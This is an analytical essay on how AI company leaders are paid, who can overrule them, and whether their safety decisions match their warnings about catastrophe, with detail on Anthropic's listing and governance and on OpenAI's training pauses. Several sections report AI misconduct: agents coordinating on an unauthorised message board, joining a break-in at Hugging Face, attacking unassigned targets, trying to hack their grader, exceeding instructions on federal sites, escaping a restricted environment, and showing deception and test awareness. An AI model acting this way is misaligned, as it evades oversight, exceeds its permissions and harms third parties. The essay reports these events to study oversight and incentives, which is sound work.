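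There are far fewer frontier developers than there were reactors. If six of them each promised $10 billion, they could cover $60 billion, about 1% of the $5 trillion loss in the earlier worked example. An accident that large might also destroy the value of the other developers just when they had to pay. Like a judgment-proof company, an insurer with $60 billion will treat a $5 trillion disaster as a $60 billion one. It has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

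Insurance premiums can still help prevent an unprecedented catastrophe if the same precautions also prevent smaller accidents. For example, better control over what AI agents can access might reduce the chance of both an expensive security breach and a permanent loss of control. Insurers would have no reason to lower premiums for a precaution that prevented only extinction.

### Applying these results to a catastrophe that has never happened

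Flammer and Bansal's results are good evidence that executives' behaviour depends partly on their time horizons, and nothing suggests that the heads of AI companies are different. But longer horizons only make executives give more weight to losses that they or their companies would bear. A patient executive could still decide that a risk to everyone else was worth taking, as DuPont's shareholders could have done.

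The nuclear evidence instead supports making small safety failures expensive as soon as they happen. If a regulator could suspend an AI model after a failed inspection, the company would lose revenue within days. Its executives would have a reason to take precautions even if they had short horizons, cared little about outsiders or thought a catastrophe impossible. This wouldn't require agreement on the probability of extinction.

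Similar inspections of AI would require small failures to be a reliable sign of larger dangers. Nuclear inspectors could examine pumps and valves whose faults they largely understood, and they still missed problems. In 1984 a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) team reviewed the management of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the NRC had known of a weakness in the cooling-water system since 1979. Equipment failures and operator errors later disabled that system. The NRC responded by designing inspections that covered the equipment as well as the managers. Inspectors of AI systems have a harder task, because a misaligned system might behave well whenever it detected a test.

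Peer inspection might also be harder to establish among AI companies. The utilities founded INPO after an accident that frightened all of them but left the industry and its regulator intact. AI companies may not get a warning of that kind. They also compete directly for customers and staff, so they have more to lose by showing each other their problems than the utilities did.

Finally, a regulator can close a reactor after a bad inspection, but it might be unable to shut down an AI system that had already copied itself to computers its developer didn't control. The regulator would need the power to suspend a model before that happened, when the company could still argue that nothing serious had gone wrong.

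## How leaders of AI companies are paid and who can overrule them

If no regulator can suspend a dangerous AI model, the decision to suspend it rests with the company's leaders or anyone who can overrule them. Some of these leaders own billions of dollars of their company's shares, and one owns almost none.

### Seven equal stakes at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, all but 24 million of them new (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

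*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders holds between 231 and 244 million shares. At the offering price, 240 million shares, about 1.3% of the company, are worth $20 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each have an annual salary of $1.4 million, which is less than each gains when the share price rises by one cent.

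In 2026 Anthropic also gave each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later. The units vest quarterly over several years after the listing, as long as the Amodeis stay at the company. Gerut mentions no safety condition. Adding one would probably make little difference, because the units are worth about $244 million at the offering price, just over 1% of what each of them already owns.

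The founders can't sell their shares yet. The restriction lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, but could end after the results for the third quarter of 2027. Some of their shares may become free to sell after about 180 days.

Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together the pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

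### Musk's targets and Altman's missing shares

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. In the months before, it gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Gerut reports that both depend on SpaceX reaching certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. If Musk meets every goal, the shares could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. None of the goals concerns the safety of xAI's models. The Mars award gives Musk a long time horizon, but it gives him a reason to prevent an AI accident only if the accident would stop him from meeting the award's goals.

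Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, holds no direct equity in the company. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that he has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. Altman now thinks he should have taken shares, because people find his choice so strange that they trust him less. When an interviewer asked whether he does the job for power, he said that would be closer to the truth, and added that he wanted interesting work that would have a lasting effect.

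OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without deciding on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, and said that the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But 2027 had been the likely date for months (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In June the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Safety may well be one of his reasons now, but the delay is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI already expected to wait.

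Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for years, and special shares have long given their founders a majority of the votes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, who can overrule him. Listed American companies have to publish pay only for their most senior executives, so the head of an AI division may not appear in the filings. The value of a division head's shares depends less on any one AI model than the value of the Amodeis' shares does, since Alphabet and Meta make much of their money from advertising.

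### What these holdings should do to a decision about safety

In the earlier worked example, skipping some safety work would raise a company's value by 2% and add one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe that destroys the company and kills its leader. Whether the leader would refuse to skip the work depends on how highly they value the rest of their life compared with their shares.

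| Shares that matter to the leader | Gain from skipping the work | Expected loss on the shares | Refuses if their life is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $400 million | $200 million | $20 billion |
| $4 billion | $80 million | $40 million | $4 billion |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An Anthropic founder who ignored the pledge would be in the top row. One who kept the pledge and cared only about the remaining 20% would be in the second row, and much readier to refuse. But a founder might care just as much about the money going to charity, which would put them back in the top row. Other very rich people have a reason to be cautious, because another billion dollars would hardly change their lives. This founder would lack that reason, since the extra billion could still buy a great deal of medicine for other people. However, someone who cares that much about strangers should also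 count those a catastrophe would kill.

Altman is in the bottom row, with no financial reason to take the risk. He should be the most cautious of these leaders if shares are the main influence on behaviour, but leaders can want to win for other reasons. In Polborn's model of a race, players' behaviour depends on how much they value winning, and someone who wants the most important job in the world may value it as much as someone with $20 billion at stake.

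Musk's awards create a stronger incentive because they pay nothing below their targets. If an award would be worth $300 billion and a 2% rise in SpaceX's value raised the chance of earning it from 50% to 55%, the expected gain would be $15 billion, compared with $400 million for an Anthropic founder. This assumes SpaceX is near its target and has met the award's other goal. The $15 billion may also mean little to Musk because he is already so rich.

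Options matter much less at Anthropic. Each founder can already exercise about 2.2 million options, less than 1% of their total stake, so they lose almost as much as any other shareholder when the price falls. The quarterly instalments are also too small to matter much. If the Amodeis' new units vest over four years, each instalment will be worth about $15 million at the offering price. Edmans and colleagues found that companies invest less in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vests, but that finding predicts little for someone who already owns $20 billion in shares.

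The end of the selling restriction in 2027 is more likely to matter. In Stein's model, managers inflate current results more when they plan to part with more of their shares at this year's price. Under the same assumptions as before, a founder who gives away 8% of their shares this year, as part of giving away 80% over ten years, keeps inflating results until the last extra dollar of earnings today costs $1.67 next year. A founder who gives away 40% in a single year continues until that dollar costs $5.50. These figures treat a gift as a sale, which is right if the charity sells the shares immediately. If the charity keeps them, a founder who cares about its work still has a reason to protect the shares' long-term value.

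These calculations don't help if the founders misjudge the danger. The heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers also had stakes in their banks, about one-twentieth as large as the founders' stakes, and both banks still collapsed.

### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of power. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven founders own about 9% of Anthropic, but a company belonging to them holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a third kind of share that lets it choose a majority of the directors, in practice four out of seven.

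No founder controls the Class F share alone. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The board would normally decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. The Trust appears to control the board because it can fill four of the seven seats, but it had left one of them empty when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October. The Trust had chosen three directors, and the other three were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at an investment firm. If all the directors had sided with whoever put them on the board, a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei would have tied, and the company's charter at that time let the chief executive break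 ties.

The Trust could win such a vote by filling its empty seat, but it doesn't fully control all four of its seats. For one of them, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the listing. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, as Reuters reports in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. So the Trust fully controls three seats, the founders can fill three, and employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

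Employees know more about the company's models than almost anyone else, and some would surely put safety first. But many own shares, so if they voted on whether to slow down, they would be voting partly on their own wealth. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation programme, and they have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion.

Investors may also have been able to get rid of the Trust. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe a "kill switch" that allowed a large enough majority of them to do so. The terms were hard to check because the Trust's agreement wasn't public. Before the listing, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that such an agreement could easily leave trustees without real power, even if nobody intended that. The listing changed the voting rules, and any investor vote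 that includes the Class F share now depends heavily on the founders.

The Trust's influence is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, who oversee the executives who decide whether to release a model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule that the most dangerous releases must go to the board.

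The trustees and directors may also lack expertise in AI. The four trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. People with these backgrounds may be good at noticing when executives are evasive, but they would depend on the company's staff to explain what a model can do.

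### OpenAI's attempt to remove Altman

OpenAI is the only one of these companies whose board has tried to remove a chief executive. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

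The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but keeping him out would have left it with almost no employees. The episode is less useful as a test of whether a board would act on a safety concern, because the reason for the dismissal is disputed. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of it, while Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a safety concern. Fried and Reiter also argue that the attempt to remove him may have made OpenAI less safe, because some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies.

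In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic has the same legal form. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint or remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own safety tests. Unless the committee steps in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group.

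Stopping one release is a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so employees might be more willing to accept it. But Fried and Reiter think the reorganisation does little to prevent a repeat of 2023, and employees can still threaten to leave. The agreement could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to loosen it if the structure makes a stock market listing difficult.

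The Foundation also has much more money at stake than Anthropic's Trust. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). If stopping a release lowered that value by 3%, the Foundation would have about $5 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors wouldn't personally lose that money, but they might hesitate to stop the release. Many of them also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

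Fan and Nguyen propose that the law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Anthropic and OpenAI already have one, so the more important question is whether the committee can halt a release or only advise.

### Two effects of founder control

Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's founders for delaying a model to test it. There is some reason to want that protection, since the executives in Graham and colleagues' survey would readily cut spending to meet an earnings target.

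Anthropic's founders can still sell their shares. Between the close of the first day's trading and the close of the third, the share price fell from $97.17 to $87.64, reducing the value of each founder's shares by about $2.3 billion. A low share price also makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in shares. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power. The company isn't short of money, but it will need fast-growing revenue or more investment to keep those promises, so it still has a reason to look good to investors now.

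The same votes remove a check on the founders. Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends on what outside shareholders would have done. They would want to stop a founder from taking a risk that was bad for the company, for example out of overconfidence. But they would have no financial reason to stop a risk that was profitable for the company but harmful to other people, and might even demand it. At DuPont, an executive who wanted to pay for the incinerator would have acted against the shareholders' financial interests. A founder who can't be outvoted can choose whether to make that kind of sacrifice.

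Lichtenberg cites data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may arise because investors accept weak voting rights only from companies they are especially keen to own. A company can also produce good returns for its shareholders while creating large risks for everyone else.

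Earlier findings seem to conflict on whether founder control makes a company safer. The studies of quarterly targets suggest that it should protect safety work, while the record of the banks and the research on overconfident executives suggest that powerful, optimistic leaders will run into dangers they didn't see. Both could be right about different precautions. Founders who already believe a month of extra testing is worthwhile can more easily approve it without impatient shareholders, but if they think a danger is imaginary, they won't spend money to prevent it, and fewer people can make them.

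Anthropic's protection from outside shareholders could outlast its founders' control. Once the Class F share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders will still struggle to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company they oversee. Some people would apply the same principle to employees who judge whether a model is safe, paying them in cash instead of shares. Suppose an evaluator owns $10 million in shares, and an alarming report would delay a release and lower the share price by 5%. Writing the report would cost the evaluator $500,000. An evaluator who owns no shares would lose nothing directly, though they might still worry about their job or disappointing their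 colleagues.

The usual reply is that a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money, because someone who gives up half a million dollars to speak out probably believes what they are saying.

Both arguments can be correct. If 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, evaluators paid in cash might warn about nine of them and raise 18 false alarms. Evaluators with shares are more reluctant to warn, so they might catch only five and raise two false alarms. The evaluators with shares would then be right in 71% of their warnings, compared with 33% for those paid in cash, but they would miss five dangerous models instead of one.

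If a false alarm leads to a few weeks of extra testing and a missed danger could be catastrophic, the company should prefer the evaluators who miss less. That is a reason to pay the people who must approve a model before release in cash rather than shares. Credibility matters more when an employee needs to persuade outsiders who can't inspect the evidence, and employees in other jobs could still give such warnings by speaking out at the risk of losing money on their own shares.

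Altman thinks that going without shares made people trust him less, because they wondered what else he wanted. An evaluator with an ordinary salary and a narrow job would probably arouse less suspicion than the head of the company.

Paying evaluators in cash would also do little where they only give advice. At OpenAI, evaluators with no financial conflict could recommend against a release, but Altman or his deputy could still approve it unless the Foundation's safety committee stepped in.

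## What leaders of AI companies say about catastrophe and what they do

Several people who decide whether to release powerful AI models have said publicly that AI might end in catastrophe. Others in the industry dismiss the idea.

| Leader | Date | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10% to 20% chance that AI ends humanity |
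| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | The risk is "definitely non-zero" (he gave no figure) |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | October 2024 | The idea that AI threatens humanity is "complete B.S." |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2017 | Talk of doomsday is "pretty irresponsible" |

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

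The two numerical ranges are rough and describe different events. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But when Amodei gave that range in 2023, he included catastrophes caused by people misusing AI as well as by misaligned models, and some people might survive the kind of catastrophe he described. Neither range included a date by which the event would happen.

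### How 10% compares with expert opinion and nuclear safety

Specialists give similar figures, though for smaller disasters. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, who judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They thought 18 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continued. If companies and governments took reasonable, cost-effective precautions, they thought this was true of five.

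The survey defined a catastrophe as anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a bad financial crash would qualify. The 18 risks also overlap, so they can't be added up. But the drop from 18 to five suggests that the experts saw affordable precautions that nobody would take without a further push. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, blames incentives, because the people best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them.

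Another of the researchers, Neil Thompson, said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. American nuclear regulators use a guideline of one large, early release of radiation per 100,000 years for each reactor. Across the country's roughly 95 reactors, that comes to about a 0.1% chance a year. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 20 times as high, and few such releases would kill a million people.

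### Why a stated probability may not guide decisions

An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is acknowledging the danger. But a decision about safety should depend on how much it would change that chance, and the public estimates don't include this.

Suppose the heads of two companies would both tell an interviewer that the total risk of extinction is 20%. One believes the risk would rise to 22% if their company closed, and the other believes it would fall to 18%. If both are right, then by the benchmark that counts everyone alive, the first company prevents 160 million expected deaths by staying open and the second causes 160 million.

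Amodei clearly thinks in terms of such differences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers do, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice, and that the right choices could make it very small. That is compatible with an estimate of 10% to 25% if he doubts that everyone will make the right choices. His doubts extend to his own industry. He named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he said this was "somewhat awkward" for him to do, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

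Leaders can also give their estimate of the risk less weight over time, as the near-miss experiments suggest. They risk little by stating an estimate in an interview, since nobody checks it against the company's budget.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks more formally when it sold shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in the risk section of its October filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

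The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) describes a September draft of the company's filing. Anthropic said the returns on its safety spending were unclear and safety had to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety. New models drive its revenue, and it said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. It also warned that its models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can reveal.

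The law partly explains these warnings. Companies must tell investors about important risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if a company's filing leaves out an important fact, so a long list of dangers protects Anthropic from shareholders who might later claim it hid them. The list doesn't protect Anthropic from people harmed by a model, whose lawyers could quote it as evidence that the company knew of the danger, much as lawyers used DuPont's internal documents.

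Anthropic's risk section runs to more than 90 pages and SpaceX's to only about 38, so legal caution doesn't explain the whole length. But length is a poor measure of how seriously a company takes extinction. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and presents misaligned models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The filing also contains little about people who don't own shares. In a passage Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". A risk section is meant to cover such threats to the business, and it leaves out nearly all of the loss from a catastrophe.

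### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program grading them.

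Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the attack took OpenAI officials by surprise. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and that the company discovered this only after the attack.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei treated the attack as a warning, even though it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He argued that a more capable group of agents, no more misaligned than these, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to them, and said that Anthropic had had similar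 but milder incidents. In the near-miss experiments, people who saw an incident as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

### Precautions that cost something

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and tests suggesting that its unreleased model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities.

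OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring. The company estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report. OpenAI's investors were reportedly disappointed with its growth at the time. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss was $12.3 billion. An executive who cared only about the next funding round would have had a strong reason to keep training.

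On 25 September OpenAI announced a second pause, which covered its most capable models and lasted until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that OpenAI itself tied the pause to a different failure on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it inside a restricted training environment.

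A few days after announcing that pause, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as a delay. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped a release planned for October after tests found what it considered high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the user's request.

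These decisions may have cost OpenAI less than they appear to. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Computers that aren't training a model can serve customers, so a pause then could have helped its revenue.

Anthropic's most visible sacrifice was over the misuse of its models. It refused to let the American government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept commercial losses for a principle, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to prevent an accident with their own models. Amodei says that Anthropic has often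 given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development.
- Governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian countries.

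Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. In November Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments and outside testing. It would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable.

Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay. In the same month the White House and several companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor costs a large AI company very little, so agreeing to hire one is weak evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices. It would be better evidence if a company delayed a release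 because of an auditor's report.

### Signs of haste

Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. This doesn't contradict the essay, in which Amodei asked for coordinated limits and not for Anthropic to stop alone. But Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

The filing is harder to reconcile with the essay on another point. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and that this process could outpace people's ability to control them. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is to complete this process, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic could consistently want a supervised version of the process and fear an unsupervised one,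 but its investors are paying for the process to succeed quickly.

OpenAI also moved quickly between its pauses. In August it said that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it had launched the model by 11 September, less than four weeks later. The new safeguards may have been ready by then, but outsiders had little way to check.

Both companies have weakened earlier promises or made them depend on rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. A rule that depends on rivals is reasonable if stopping alone would achieve nothing, but it can also let the least careful developer set the standard for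 the others, as in Polborn's model of a race.

OpenAI's most specific promise about resources did not last either. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power.

### Did caution come before the incidents or after them?

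| Precaution in 2026 | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | The July break-in and worrying tests of an unreleased model |
| Amodei's call to slow down in September | Faster AI progress and the July break-in |
| OpenAI's pause in September | A model's escape from a restricted environment |
| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Worrying tests of that model |

Warnings came well before the incidents. In January Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI, and by June he was writing that serious risks from AI acting on its own might be close. But companies mostly made large changes in their conduct after something had gone wrong. The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back before any customer had used it, although it did so during a pause caused by an earlier failure.

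Amodei has a coherent argument for not slowing down until models were dangerous enough to study. He says that when people proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. In terms of the earlier model of when to switch on a superintelligent system, he thinks *r*, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now.

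It doesn't excuse OpenAI's failure to notice the message board, because monitoring its own training runs would have been useful at any stage. The company did respond faster than Boeing. It slowed down within weeks of an attack that hurt nobody, whereas Boeing kept its aircraft flying after a crash that killed 189 people. But OpenAI's first round of improvements didn't prevent the escape in September, and waiting for a failure before taking more care works only if every failure is survivable.

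### Does a careful developer at the front lower the risk?

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy mainly as what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and its rivals then copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

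If he is right, Anthropic's leaders may be giving catastrophe its full weight. They would need to believe that the good example reduces risk more than the extra speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It would be easier to hold him to this if he had said what evidence would convince him of that.

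### Who ends up running an AI company

Most people who expect AI companies to make catastrophe more likely don't start one. Amodei recalls facing a "haunting question" in his early years in the field about whether to work on AI at all, and people who decided against it are not running frontier developers today.

This can produce overconfident leaders even if everyone reasons honestly. Suppose each new AI company raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ten people independently estimate the effect of starting one, with errors that have a standard deviation of two points. Each has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that their company would lower the risk, so the chance that at least one does so is more than 97%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

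Leaders who put the total risk at 10% or more are not unusually relaxed about it. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, between about 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Founders probably stand out more for their confidence that their own company makes things better. Some employees of these companies are worried too. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing humans within a decade at more than 10%. But if the staff who most doubt their company's strategy resign, those who stay will agree with its leaders more than outsiders do. A survey could test this by asking founders, current staff and former staff how much their company changes the risk, instead of how large the risk is.

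### Fear as marketing

Some critics think AI companies talk about danger because it helps sell their products. A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, and Anthropic tries to attract business customers by stressing how careful it is. The company told investors it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI.

Marketing can't be the whole reason AI leaders warn of catastrophe, because Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Warnings of extinction also invite regulation and might frighten customers away. But a sincere belief can still be good for business, and a company may talk most about the risks that make its products look impressive.

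The critics quoted in 刘's report make a more specific accusation about OpenAI's pauses. They suggest that a developer could say it paused a training run for safety when the run was simply going badly, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar doubt about Amodei's call to slow down. When he made it, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and a leading company gains if every company keeps its current position. Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal although neither had that lead to protect. But a slowdown could give them time to catch up, so their support isn't clear evidence of sincerity either.

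### Records that could settle the question

Ordinary short-termism would explain the constant releases even if executives held no unusual beliefs about AI. To test this explanation, researchers would need companies' internal plans as well as their announcements, including each model's planned and actual release dates, who asked for any delay and whether a senior executive overruled them. If short horizons matter, safety delays should become rarer just before a funding round or a stock market listing.

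Anthropic's founders will be free to sell more of their shares in 2027, on dates set in advance by the terms of the listing. The dates don't depend on how dangerous AI is, so if the company speeds up its releases or cuts safety work just before them, short time horizons would be a better explanation than a change of belief about the danger. This would still be much weaker evidence than the studies of vesting at ordinary companies, because it would come from one company on one occasion.

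Data on safety budgets are scarce. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic estimated safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in a single week, 13 to 20 July (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The figure could understate the effort because it leaves out salaries, and some safety research needs many people but little compute. It could also be too high if Anthropic counted work that mainly makes its products more reliable.

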